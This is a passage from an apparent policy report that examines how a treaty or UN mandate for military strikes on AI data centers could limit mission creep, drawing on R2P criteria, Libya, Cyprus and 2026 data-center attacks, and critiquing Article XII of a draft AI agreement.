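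Bellamy recommends dropping the criteria, arguing that states will probably never agree on them and that their supporters exaggerate their usefulness. In the eighteen years since, states have not agreed. This is a problem for an AI mandate because the United States and China both resisted the criteria in 2005, and MIRI's draft agreement needs those two countries to lead its coalition. Still, the members of a treaty could write such tests into their own rules without persuading the whole UN.

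### Responsibility while protecting

Another weakness of the tests is that governments apply them only once, before the first strike. On 17 March 2011, with an army close to Benghazi, a fair-minded member of the Security Council could have concluded that intervening in Libya passed most of the tests. But nothing in governments' answers limited what NATO did at Sirte seven months later.

Brazil, which had abstained on Libya, tried to fix this. President Dilma Rousseff told the General Assembly that September that people talked a great deal about the responsibility to protect and very little about responsibility while protecting. In November her government sent the UN a short paper under that name. It asked for several things:

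- states should exhaust peaceful means first and carefully analyze the likely consequences of force
- the Council should limit each authorization in its legal terms, its operations and its duration, and states should keep to its letter and spirit
- force should do no more harm than it was meant to prevent
- states should follow these guidelines throughout an operation
- the Council should monitor how states interpret and carry out its resolutions, and hold them to account

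The United States and several European governments responded coolly. They objected most to the paper's requirement that steps be taken in a strict order, which they thought would delay action while people died. Brazil's foreign minister, Antonio Patriota, hosted a discussion in New York in February 2012, and Brazil then softened the requirement, describing the order as logical rather than chronological. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon discussed the proposal in a report that summer. But Brazil's term on the Security Council had ended in December 2011, it never put forward a resolution, and it stopped promoting the idea after Patriota left office in 2013.

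In 2012 Ruan Zongze, a scholar at the Chinese foreign ministry's research institute, published a concept similar to the proposal, called "responsible protection", which forbade using protection to overthrow a government. China would probably support an AI mandate only with a promise that it would not be used to overthrow a government.

The most valuable part of Brazil's paper was its demand for continuous scrutiny. In the case of the two data centers, the coalition would have to reapply the tests when the trucks left with half the chips, before it bombed the warehouse, and before it bombed the warehouse's power line. Each new target might still pass, but the members would have to defend it on its own merits.

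### Just cause and a harm that has not happened

When the coalition meets to decide about the two data centers, nobody has died. The 2001 criteria could still allow force, since ICISS would let states act on "clear evidence of likely large scale killing". The commission reasoned that states would otherwise have to wait for a genocide to begin before stopping it. It also counted deaths resulting from a state's neglect or inability to act, and saw no moral difference between dangers from governments and from others. A company's data center could therefore qualify if the government could not or would not close it.

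Evidence that would justify force is harder to find for superintelligence than for genocide. People who plan a genocide leave traces, such as lists of names, weapons shipments and earlier massacres, which investigators can compare with past cases. ICISS notes that some UN officials and Security Council members knew of the planning in Rwanda before the killing started. Superintelligence has no past cases. The United Nations panel wanted evidence of both capability and specific intent before anyone used force preventively, but the engineers at the two sites have no intent to kill, and experts disagree about what their system will be able to do.

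A coalition might try to make up for weak evidence by pointing to the size of the possible loss. Some 8 billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to 8,000 expected deaths, about the number of people Bosnian Serb forces murdered at Srebrenica in 1995. By this reasoning, almost any large training run would justify a war, including runs by the coalition's own members. If high stakes can satisfy the test at any probability, the test no longer separates good cases from bad ones. The coalition would need a minimum standard of evidence that does not fall as the imagined harm grows.

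It could instead treat the breach of the agreed training limit as the just cause. A breach is far easier to prove, and a country that had signed the agreement would have little basis for objecting. But ICISS did not accept rule-breaking as a reason for war, and the two sites may be well over a cautious limit without being close to developing anything dangerous.

### Intentions that lead to the same strike

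ICISS required that relieving suffering be the primary purpose of an intervention, but it accepted other motives. It thought some self-interest might even be necessary, because a government may have to show voters a national benefit before they accept the costs and casualties. *Humanitarian Intervention and Disinterestedness* (2007) calls this approach a "hierarchy of motives", in which selfish reasons are acceptable as long as the humanitarian one ranks first.

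Ranking motives helps when they lead to different actions. If a state invades to stop a massacre but also wants an oil field, observers can judge which motive is stronger by where it sends its troops. In the AI example, fear of superintelligence and fear of a competitor lead to the same strike, so observers can't tell from the strike which fear is stronger.

ICISS suggested three outward signs of good intentions: acting with other states, having the region's support, and having the support of the people the operation is meant to help. These signs work badly when force is used to stop dangerous AI development. Ten countries could act together and all be competitors of the target. The target's neighbors may be its customers, so they may oppose the operation for commercial reasons. Superintelligence puts everyone on Earth at risk, including the citizens of the country under attack, and no institution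 can consent on their behalf.

The coalition could learn more about its members' motives by making them commit in advance on questions where safety and rivalry favor different choices. For example, a government that wants nobody to have superintelligence should be willing to have captured chips destroyed, while one that wants to win the race would prefer to keep them. Members could also agree beforehand on what the target must do to avoid an attack, and any member that kept asking for harsher terms would draw scrutiny.

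Some writers doubt that intentions matter at all. In Carnegie Council's *Ending Tyranny in Iraq* (2005), the law professor Fernando Tesón defended the Iraq war as humanitarian because it rid the world of a dictator. Kenneth Roth, then head of Human Rights Watch, answered that such arguments had given intervention a bad name. Dorf on Law's *Humanitarian Intervention* (2026) offers a better approach. Discussing Iran, it accepts that an intervention could be justified despite an ulterior motive, but points out that motives usually affect how a state fights. In its view, President Trump's suggestion that unarmed Iranians should shelter until the bombing ended and then overwhelm what was left of the regime was fantastical. A government mainly trying to protect those people would probably have given more thought to how they would survive.

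The commission also left room for regime change. It ruled out overthrowing a government as a goal, but added that "disabling that regime's capacity to harm its own people may be essential" and that what this requires will vary from case to case. In Libya, the capacity to harm was an army under Gaddafi's command. In an AI case, it could include the chips, the power supply, the engineers and the ministry that pays them. A coalition member that has long wanted to remove the country's government could therefore pursue that aim without openly contradicting the commission's text.

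### When the tests favor a wider war

Last resort is the test that the attacks on Iran most clearly failed, since both began during negotiations. ICISS required states only to have reasonable grounds for believing that untried alternatives would fail, not to try every one. Such grounds are easy to find in the AI case. An embargo on new chips would not affect the 100,000 already installed at one of the sites, which could pass the training limit in about three hours. The coalition could also make a final offer that it expects the other side to refuse, as critics say NATO did at Rambouillet. A stricter rule would require the coalition to publish the offer and show that a government with nothing to hide could accept it.

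The proportional means test depends heavily on how the coalition defines the threat. If the threat is the training run in progress, cutting the electricity to both sites would stop it, although engineers might restore the power within a day, as they did in Serbia. If the threat is the country's existing stock of chips, the coalition has to destroy the buildings and pursue the trucks carrying chips away. If the threat is that the country might ever build superintelligence, the minimum necessary force could include occupation. The test can't limit a war whose stated purpose is unlimited. Weighing the damage against what states hope to prevent wouldn't limit it either, because almost any damage is smaller than human extinction.

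The requirement of reasonable prospects can favor a larger war over a limited attack. Suppose planners think that bombing the two sites has a one in four chance of stopping the country's AI program for five years, because chips and trained models will survive elsewhere, while a campaign to replace the government has a one in two chance. Judged only by the likelihood of success, the limited attack fails and the war for regime change passes. ICISS would reject that choice, since it did not accept regime change as a goal and held that intervention is wrong if it sets off a larger conflict. The proper conclusion would be to leave the sites alone. But officials who believe that the sites may end humanity will find that very hard to accept, and the higher chance of success will be a strong argument for the larger plan.

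The coalition can reduce this pressure by promising less. If it defines success as a delay of one or two years, the limited strike has a much better chance of passing the test. The June 2025 attack on Iran would have looked reasonable by that kind of standard, since it set Iran's nuclear program back several months. Trump instead announced that the program was gone, so any sign of recovery looked like a failure that called for more bombing.

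The same requirement would exempt the most important countries. ICISS concluded that it would probably rule out military action against any permanent member of the Security Council or other major power, because a large war would follow. The commission acknowledged the double standard and replied that being unable to intervene everywhere is no reason never to intervene. This is a good reply for massacres, since people saved in one country are saved whatever happens in another. It is much weaker for superintelligence, which would endanger everyone wherever it was built. Destroying two data centers in a middle-sized country achieves little if larger ones keep running in the United States and China. Unless the great powers have already stopped their own development, such a strike probably fails the test even if it destroys its targets.

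If the Security Council was deadlocked, ICISS suggested an emergency session of the General Assembly, or action by a regional organization that would seek the Council's approval afterward. It also asked the five permanent members not to veto humanitarian operations where their vital interests were not at stake. They would almost certainly regard advanced AI as a vital interest, so they would keep their vetoes.

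### Would a recognized reason restrain leaders or help them?

People worried that rulers would use humanitarian war as a pretext long before the UN existed. In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius defended war on behalf of oppressed foreigners, but admitted that greedy rulers would abuse the idea. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel objected in 1758 that it "furnishes ambition with numberless pretexts". Most governments agree with Vattel. In *The Myth of Humanitarian Intervention*, Heller counts only two, Britain and Denmark, that have specifically endorsed a legal right to humanitarian intervention without the Security Council, and more than 140 that have condemned it.

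Goodman (2006), in *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War*, argued that legalizing humanitarian intervention would probably discourage wars with hidden motives. Goodman notes that nearly every state that uses force offers a legal justification for it. If the law recognized a humanitarian justification, some leaders with other ambitions would adopt it. Officials and voters would then come to believe the stated reason, and human rights experts would gain influence inside the government. The public would judge the policy by whether it helped the victims, so it would be harder to continue once they were safe, or to switch to another aim.

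Goodman supports this with research on how disputes turn into wars. The political scientists John Vasquez and Marie Henehan studied military confrontations between states from 1816 to 1992. When a major power confronted a minor one, the probability of war was about 48 percent if the dispute was over territory, about 12 percent if it was over the other country's government, and 9 percent if it was over foreign policy. So if the law allowed force on humanitarian grounds, and this led a ruler to describe a territorial dispute as one over human rights, the dispute should be less likely to end in war.

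The statistics are weaker than they look. None of the studies isolated humanitarian disputes, so Goodman had to use the closest available category, disputes over another country's regime, and acknowledges that the inferences are speculative. States may also go to war over territory more often because they care about it more. If so, describing a territorial dispute in different terms would not make them want the territory less.

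Jane Stromseth, another law professor, had already raised a simpler objection, which Goodman quotes. Even with strict criteria, a new legal ground would give states "another theory" to justify wars they have already decided to fight. She preferred to let acceptance of such interventions develop gradually, case by case. Her argument is about leaders who have made up their minds, while Goodman's is mostly about leaders who are still drifting toward war and might talk themselves into a different war. Both kinds of leader exist, and nobody knows in what proportion.

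Heller thinks that genuine humanitarian interventions are very rare. He cites a study by Andreas Krieg that found only three of nine interventions between 1991 and 2003 to be primarily humanitarian: northern Iraq, Somalia and East Timor. These figures show that states seldom intervene mainly for humanitarian reasons. They are weaker evidence on whether a legal right to do so would produce more false claims, because the intervening states acted without one and often relied on other justifications. When the United States invaded Grenada in 1983, it expressly declined to claim a right of humanitarian intervention.

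For this report, the most important weakness in Goodman's argument is that public justifications can keep a leader from stopping early as well as from changing aims. Goodman cites the political scientist Jack Snyder's account of Lord Palmerston, the nineteenth-century British statesman, who sometimes felt bound to act on his own rhetoric. But in Snyder's example, the rhetoric made Palmerston press his negotiators to refuse concessions. Kuperman made a similar point about the leaders who had described Gaddafi as a monster. A president who had told the public that two data centers might kill everyone would find it very difficult to end the operation while 50,000 chips were still missing.

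The 2003 Iraq war is also a warning about the kind of justification used for force. Goodman cites polls in which only small minorities of Americans favored invading to save the Iraqi people. The Bush administration presented the war mostly as a way to remove dangerous weapons, which turned out not to exist. That fits Goodman's claim that the humanitarian argument is a poor excuse for a war of choice. A right to destroy dangerous AI would be much closer to the weapons argument, because it would appeal to voters' fears for their own lives and depend on secret intelligence about buildings that few outsiders had entered. If Goodman is right that some justifications restrain leaders better than others, this one would probably be among the worst at restraining them.

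### The problem of successful prevention

Even an honest, successful operation may look like a fraud. In 2014 Roland Paris, a political scientist at the University of Ottawa, described five problems built into interventions that aim to prevent atrocities. Interveners always have mixed motives, which invites suspicion. If they succeed, they can't prove that the massacre would have happened. People can see the harm they cause but not the harm they prevented. Once they avert the immediate danger, they cannot easily leave, because it may return. And they will intervene in some places but not in others, which looks hypocritical.

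CIPS's *Is It Possible to Meet ‘The Responsibility to Protect’?* concludes that the responsibility to protect faces a dilemma. If states do nothing, critics call the principle hollow, and if they act and prevent the atrocity, critics are still likely to judge them harshly. The debate over Benghazi followed this pattern and continued for years after the fighting there ended.

Four scholars replied in the journal *International Peacekeeping*. Ramesh Thakur, who had served on ICISS, disputed that the problems were structural. David Mutimer asked whose problems they were. David Chandler argued that the UN had separated the responsibility to protect from military intervention, so that the principle could survive without the wars. Robert Pape had already proposed a different standard in 2012, under which states should intervene only when a government's campaign of mass killing is under way, they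 have a workable plan in which they would suffer almost no casualties, and they have a strategy for lasting security afterward.

Some of the difficulties Paris identified, especially mixed motives, affect every war. Pape's standard largely removes the problem of proof, because everyone can see the killing before the intervention starts. A coalition against superintelligence could not use this standard, because once people were dying it would be too late to help them. It would have to act on a forecast, which would remain untested if the strike worked. The public would see wrecked buildings and dead engineers, and skeptics could always claim that the threat had been invented.

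The difficulty of leaving is the most direct cause of mission creep. Because the country's engineers would still know how to build another data center, the coalition would have to go home and accept the risk, keep aircraft nearby and bomb every suspicious building, or install a government that promised to cooperate. ICISS wanted interveners to plan for the aftermath before they attacked, which would have been good advice in Libya. But for a coalition worried about AI, making such a plan could widen the war, because the only plan that seemed to guarantee lasting safety would be one that replaced the country's government.

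## Writing the mandate: purpose, targets and stopping point

No government has published a mandate for striking AI facilities, so the best text to examine is Article XII of the draft agreement. Its nine paragraphs on Protective Actions improve on the Security Council's Libya resolution by specifying which war aims are forbidden and when an operation must end. But almost every limit in the article includes a phrase that a government could stretch, either because it wanted a wider war or because it was frightened and in a hurry.

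### Any party may act

Under paragraph 2, a single member state can attack if it has "credible evidence" that a government or anyone else is working toward ASI in breach of the agreement, or "imminently intends" to, and if its response is necessary and proportionate. The Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, does not have to approve the attack and reviews it only afterwards. A small member state with an old grudge against its neighbor would therefore have the same permission to attack as the United States or China.

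An older treaty gave its parties a similar permission. In 1960 Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the independence and constitution of Cyprus. If they could not agree on joint action, each reserved the right to act alone "with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty had created. In July 1974 Greek-backed officers overthrew the island's president, and Turkey invaded five days later, citing that clause. The coup government fell within days. In August, after peace talks broke down, Turkish forces advanced again until they held more than a third of the island, and they are still there. Turkey says it was protecting Turkish Cypriots, who had reason to be afraid. But the treaty allowed a party to act alone only to restore the 1960 settlement, and Turkey alone decided when it had done that.

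The evidence requirement in Article XII is weaker than it looks because Article II presumes the aim, which is usually the hard part to prove. If AI development breaks the training limits without authorization from the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), the draft's inspectorate, the parties must assume that its purpose is to create ASI. A party accused of a violation has five days to explain itself, but the accuser doesn't have to wait. The draft provides no such procedure for a country outside the agreement.

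The CTB can authorize larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, so a hospital group in a member state could legally train a large diagnostic model. Training the same model in a non-member state would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, because the draft gives non-members no way to ask for permission. The presumption can also cover fairly modest work, such as a company adapting an open model to its own business. The draft bans further training of existing models above 10^23 operations, and a company with 1,000 H100 chips could pass that limit in a little over a day.

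If a delay would be dangerous, the CTB's director-general can immediately change the training limits, the size of a covered chip cluster and the boundaries of banned research. The change lasts thirty days unless the United States or China vetoes it, and then needs the Executive Council's approval to continue. This is sensible for inspections, but Article XII relies on the same definitions, so one official could immediately turn a legal data center into a possible military target.

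Paragraph 2 also makes force a last resort, after steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The rule does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A training run is nearly always time-sensitive, so the exception would cover most of the cases the rule is meant for. The larger of the two sites in the running example could pass the limit in about three hours.

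### Regime change as a means

Paragraph 5 limits Protective Actions strictly to preventing ASI. Parties may not use them as "a pretext for territorial acquisition, regime change, resource extraction, or broader military objectives". This is the draft's main protection against a wider war, but the word "pretext" weakens it. A government clearly breaks the rule if it pretends to fear ASI in order to overthrow an enemy. But a government that sincerely believes ASI can only be prevented by replacing the target country's government can argue that regime change is a necessary means and not a pretext. Obama, Cameron and Sarkozy could have accepted a rule worded this way in April 2011, when they wrote that NATO had to keep bombing while Gaddafi held power.

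The same paragraph prohibits "permanent occupation or annexation". That wording could allow a very long occupation. Turkey has kept troops in northern Cyprus for half a century without annexing it or calling their presence permanent. Resolution 1973 had a better rule for Libya. It excluded an occupation force "of any form".

The ban on resource extraction does not clearly protect the most valuable things in the building, the chips and trained models. Paragraph 3 allows parties to seize chips. Nothing in the article stops a state that does so from copying the models it finds or from keeping the chips, provided it houses them in a monitored facility.

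A smaller problem is the wording of the ban on regime change. *Article XII*, the version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, states that Protective Actions "shall not be used" as a pretext. The version by Scher and colleagues has "are not used". Most of their draft is in the present tense, so they probably intended no difference, but treaty lawyers use "shall" to mark an obligation, and a ban on regime change needs that word.

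The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for Protective Actions make the ban harder to interpret. One is Operation Desert Fox, four days of American and British bombing in December 1998 after Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors. Its targets included Republican Guard barracks and the headquarters of security services that kept Saddam Hussein in power. Less than two months earlier, a US law had made his removal official policy. A government accused of pursuing regime change under Article XII could reply that the draft's commentary cites Desert Fox as a precedent.

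### What the coalition could hit

Paragraph 3 lists cyber sabotage, seizure of covered chip clusters, military action against AI hardware, and disabling "specific facilities or assets directly enabling AI development". These are only examples, because "such as" introduces the list.

Power stations are the most likely addition to the targets. The draft's definition of AI hardware includes networking equipment, cooling equipment and power supplies. Engineers normally use "power supply" for a box inside a server, but the definition isn't limited to equipment inside the building. The word "directly" gives some protection to a power station that serves a whole city, since it enables AI no more directly than it enables the city's hospitals. It gives much less to a gas plant that a company built beside its data center to run the chips.

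Article XV of the draft agreement, which covers withdrawal, lists equipment for making advanced chips as an example of "ASI-enabling assets". The draft counts a chip as advanced if it is made with a 28-nanometer or finer process. The 28-nanometer process went into mass production around 2011 and is still used for chips in cars, televisions and internet routers. A coalition could therefore describe a plant that has never made an AI chip as an asset that enables superintelligence.

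The article does not mention people. Most readers would take "assets" to mean objects, but intelligence agencies also use the word for people, and the Israeli campaign of June 2025, which Scher and colleagues also cite as a precedent, killed nuclear scientists. The laws of war protect civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, raises the question of whether technicians at a data center that serves an army might lose that protection. An engineer training a commercial model is not fighting anyone and should keep it. A mandate could easily state this.

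MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an informal guide to the draft, describes Article XII as covering "narrow, targeted" operations against "facilities developing ASI". That wording would be a better rule than the article's own.

There are also very many possible targets, because any cluster above 16 H100s counts as a covered chip cluster. MIRI compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Owning one does not justify an attack without evidence of work toward ASI. But paragraph 3 lets parties seize clusters of this size, and a target may have to surrender them before an attack ends. The table extends the two-year estimate for a banned run on 16 chips to larger clusters, and adds how easily Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find each size.

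| H100-equivalent chips | Approximate cost, 2025 | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Ease of finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 2 years | Challenging |
| 100 | $3 million | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | $30 million | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | $300 million | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | $3 billion | 3 hours | Easy |

Only the last two rows describe buildings that a coalition could count from outside with any confidence. The clusters in the first three rows could be in a basement, a university or an ordinary office block. The threshold might also fall. According to a footnote to *Article II*, the online version of the definitions in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 16 chips is twice the book's "clearly-safe limit", and Scher and colleagues think the CTB might have to lower the number to eight. A low threshold is a poor basis for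 deciding what to bomb, though it is reasonable for registering chips, where a false alarm takes up an inspector's afternoon.

### Shared buildings

In 2026, two wars showed how hard it is to contain the damage from an attack on a data center. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged, perhaps by a drone aimed at something nearby. UNIDIR counts this as the first documented case of an armed force deliberately targeting commercial data centers. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, people in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and the sites were still not working normally eleven days later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that in September Amazon concluded it could not recover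 data stored only at two of the facilities, though most customers had copies elsewhere.

The range of targets soon widened. According to Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on 5 March. Six days later an Iranian news agency listed dozens of sites in the region, including some belonging to Microsoft and Google, as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure," The Intercept reported. By October Iran's security chief was threatening undersea cables as well.

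Russia and Ukraine followed a similar sequence that autumn. In late September, Russian strikes damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers, which Moscow claimed were supporting Ukraine's armed forces. On the night of 7 October, Ukrainian drones hit a data center belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, and two more within days. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, notes that Ukraine had not previously made Russian companies' data centers part of its campaign. President Zelensky described the strikes as a response in kind. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reported that by 23 October drones had also hit a data center belonging to the bank Sber and a server farm belonging to the social network VKontakte.

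Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, reports that Yandex's cloud business had about 64,000 customers. Russians had trouble with email, taxis and payments, and an online psychotherapy service was among the businesses that lost their servers. Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026) reports that glucose monitors were also affected, and finds that organizations in Belarus, Moldova and Central Asia depend on Yandex's services.

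Ukraine was fighting an invader and had not promised to limit its targets, so the spread from Yandex to a bank was not mission creep. The civilian damage is more useful evidence. Scher and colleagues decided against requiring data centers to be far from cities, partly because they think parties could probably shut the centers down "without much collateral damage". That may be true of a building used only to train AI, but two of the Yandex sites also ran everyday cloud services. The draft tells parties to avoid mixing AI chips with other computers, but countries outside the agreement, which are the most likely targets, would have no reason to comply.

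The attacker may not find out whether the strike worked. The three Yandex sites housed all of the company's supercomputers, and Yandex has not disclosed whether any were damaged. A coalition authorized to fight until it had destroyed the chips would not know when to stop.

### Is a commercial data center a lawful target?

Whether a state may go to war is a separate legal question from what it may attack once it is fighting, so a coalition with Security Council authorization would still have to follow the laws of war, which allow attacks only on military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes "an effective contribution to military action" and destroying it offers "a definite military advantage". *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Schmitt, 2026) emphasizes that civilian infrastructure has to meet both conditions.

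This is a serious problem for a mandate to prevent superintelligence. A company's training run contributes nothing to its country's military action unless the armed forces use the model or plan to. Supporters of a strike could reply that ASI would be the most powerful weapon ever made and that any army would use it. But the Just Security standard requires near certainty about future military use, and Yudkowsky himself argues that nobody could control ASI well enough to use it. The rivalry argument fits the legal test better than the safety argument, since a government trying to keep AGI from an enemy's army can at least point to a military advantage. A coalition that cared only about human survival would therefore be tempted to describe the data center as part of the enemy's war effort, a description that would also cover the defense ministry and the barracks.

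Article II treats doubt in the opposite way from the laws of war. When there is doubt about whether an object is military, the prevailing legal view is that an attacker must treat it as civilian. Under Article II, doubt about the purpose of a training run counts against the people running it. The two rules answer different questions, but an officer planning a strike would have to apply both to the same building. The officer also could not order a strike to find out what the building is used for. Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guard had struck Amazon's sites to identify their role in supporting the enemy, but Just Security points out that the law requires an attacker to establish that role before striking.

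If the building serves an army as well as civilians, the prevailing view is that the whole building becomes a lawful target. Lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian servers inside counts when deciding if an attack would cause excessive civilian harm. The United States and Israel do not count it, at least when no part of the building can be attacked separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross does. Under either view, an attacker has to consider foreseeable injuries and deaths, such as those from a failure of medical services, but not inconvenience. Moffet and Travers conclude that attacks on data centers are generally unlawful. That seems too strong for a site that runs targeting software, but their worry about bombs that cannot hit one server without hitting the next is reasonable.

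The draft agreement is vague about civilian harm, where it most needs to be precise. Paragraph 4 tells parties to minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", and sets no upper limit on that harm. The laws of war also let attackers consider military success when choosing precautions. However, they prohibit attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, even if the mission requires them. Paragraph 4 would not release anyone from that rule, but commanders tend to work from the text in front of them.

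### The public statement and the stopping conditions

Under paragraph 6, a state taking Protective Action must publish a statement when the action begins, or "as soon as security permits". The statement must explain the protective purpose, identify the activities and assets under attack, give the conditions for stopping, and promise to stop once the target meets them. NATO's published conditions for Kosovo helped to keep its aims steady, but they came almost three weeks into the bombing, so requiring them at the start is an improvement.

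However, the attacker writes the statement, and the article does not bar it from issuing a second one with a longer list or from attacking assets missing from the statement. The article also does not address what happened in Libya, where NATO's official conditions stayed the same while three leaders announced a harsher one in a newspaper. This matters because a target government will respond to the harshest demand it hears from anyone important.

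Paragraph 7 contains three stopping conditions, any one of which ends the operation. The first is certification by the coalition that the prohibited activity has ceased, which raises the question of who certifies. The second is verified surrender or destruction of covered chip clusters or "ASI-enabling assets". This may be hard to measure, because it could require a country to prove that it has no cluster of 17 chips anywhere, and chipmaking equipment may count as well. This condition may also include "sufficient safeguards" against restricted research. Research happens in people's heads and on ordinary laptops, so a government could surrender every chip and still not satisfy an attacker who wanted guarantees about its scientists.

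The third condition is a decision by the attacking state that the threat has abated. This lets a government stop without anyone else's agreement, but it puts no pressure on a government that wants to continue.

Paragraph 5 sets yet another stopping point, when the coalition verifies that "the threat no longer exists". That threat could remain after training had ended at both sites and the chips had been destroyed, because the country could still have engineers, money and a motive. An attacker that wanted to continue would cite paragraph 5, and the target would cite paragraph 7.

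### What a treaty can authorize

Paragraph 2 applies to both members and non-members that act "in violation of" the agreement. Strictly speaking, a non-member cannot violate it, because treaties bind only the states that consent to them. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state outside a treaty has an obligation under it only if it expressly accepts that obligation in writing.

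Threatening a country until it signed would not solve the problem, because the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state's consent was obtained by a threat of force that breaches the UN Charter. Article XII applies to every government that stays out, so a reluctant late joiner might later argue that it had signed under threat. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join willingly or under economic pressure, which the rule does not cover.

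Withdrawing would not end a state's exposure to Protective Actions either. The state must give twelve months' notice, and during that time it must remove or disable its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment. It remains subject to Protective Actions even after it leaves. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as a precedent, because the Security Council imposed sanctions in 2006 after the country had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Council had authority over North Korea because it was a UN member, whatever other treaties it had left. The case supports going to the Council, but it is weak evidence that members of a treaty can use force against a former member on their own authority.

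Article XII avoids part of the difficulty by relying on self-defense under Article 51 of the Charter. A strike that really is self-defense is lawful without the agreement, and the agreement cannot make any other strike on an outsider lawful. In paragraph 8, the parties also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or to retaliate for it, even with sanctions. That promise would bind the attacker's fellow members, but not the country under attack, the Security Council or the International Court of Justice. It also removes a restraint, because fear of sanctions from friendly governments helps keep a small war from growing.

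Force against a member is easier to justify, since the member agreed to it. The African Union's founding treaty of 2000 lets the Union intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. But an assembly of all the members' leaders makes the decision, and in 2016 it declined to send troops to Burundi when Burundi's government objected. That is a much safer model than the Cyprus arrangement. The draft agreement includes the Security Council only as one of the bodies a party might appeal to before it attacks. Requiring a Council resolution for any strike on a non-member would fix the largest legal flaw in Article XII, but it would also give Russia, France and Britain a veto.

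### The case for a written mandate, and the case for a wide one

Scher and colleagues considered leaving force out of the text, noting that arms-control agreements often leave it implicit and that governments will act to protect themselves whatever a treaty contains. They included it because they think deterrence is central to the agreement and works better when everyone knows what will happen. Including it also let them add limits against misuse. MIRI argues that frightened states might attack rival projects anyway, and that inspections and dispute procedures would give them something to try first.

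The last argument is the strongest, but explicit permission also makes force easier to propose. An official who wants to strike then has to argue only that the conditions are met, not that a strike could be legal.

A more difficult objection is that a mandate limited to chips and buildings may leave the danger in place, because bombing two data centers would not stop algorithms from improving. Most of the reasoning comes from the draft's own commentary. Better algorithms steadily reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, and progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2. After another jump of that size, 16 chips could do in about 100 days what now takes them two years. An entirely different method might need hardly any specialized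 chips. If the trend continued long enough, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those.

A mandate wide enough to remove the danger would have to cover researchers, published papers and eventually home computers, and it could never end. A better mandate would aim only to delay development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world's AI chips and the factories that make them were gone, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed for ASI. Two strikes and an embargo would not achieve that, but they could delay a country that cannot make its own chips by years, leaving time for diplomacy.

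Whether a narrow mandate is enough depends on how close the danger is. If the target country is still years from superintelligence, there is time for a second decision if the mandate misses something. Someone who believes the surviving chips could produce superintelligence within weeks will think it reckless to require a second decision. But that belief would also justify almost any war, and nobody yet knows how to measure how close a project is to superintelligence.

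### A tighter clause for the two data centers

The following wording is an illustration for the running example. No government or organization has proposed it, and it leaves out certification, expiry and review.

1. Participating states may use force only to stop AI training at Site A and Site B, within the boundaries on the attached map.
2. Within those boundaries they may disable computing, cooling and electrical equipment.
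3. They shall not attack anything outside those boundaries, including power stations, transmission lines, chip factories, warehouses, vehicles and other data centers. The only exception is a weapon that is firing at their forces or about to do so.
4. They shall not attack any person because of that person's work in science, industry or government.
5. They shall not try to remove the government, arm its opponents or keep forces in the country for any length of time.
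6. They shall destroy any chips they capture, and shall not copy or keep any trained model.
7. When they judge whether an attack would cause excessive harm, they shall count damage to civilian computer services in the same building.
8. This permission ends when each site has used less than one megawatt of electricity for fourteen days in a row, whatever the reason. No statement by a participating state can add a further condition.
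9. If training starts elsewhere, participating states shall obtain a new mandate before using force there.

The coalition is most likely to stretch the clause through the exception for weapons in paragraph 3. Air forces prefer to destroy air defenses before flying other missions, and NATO began its air campaign in Serbia by attacking them across the whole country. Under this wording, the coalition would have to rely on cruise missiles, stealth aircraft or sabotage, and accept more risk to its crews. No wording can prevent members from claiming self-defense outside the mandate if the target retaliates.

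The electricity test is crude, but the government under attack could pass it by keeping the power off for two weeks, without surrendering its scientists or leaving office. Outsiders could check compliance with thermal images and grid records. One megawatt is enough to run and cool roughly 700 H100s, which could still exceed the draft agreement's training limit in about 17 days. The clause allows this because the same chips would need more than four years for a run a hundred times larger, and a coalition that insisted on zero would have to search the building.

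Naming the sites also gives their owners time to empty them. To prevent this, the coalition could give every member a sealed list before the first strike and publish it afterward. Nobody could then add a building to the list and claim it had always been there.

The mandate would not cover the 50,000 chips that left on trucks. They can't train anything while they sit in a warehouse. Running them together would take about 70 megawatts, as much as a small city uses, so the new site would be fairly easy to find. The owners might instead split them into fifty clusters of 1,000, which would be much harder to find, and each cluster could exceed the training limit in 12 days. To act against them, the coalition would need a second mandate and would have to explain why the first strike had not been enough.

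## Who certifies the threat, and who certifies that it has ended

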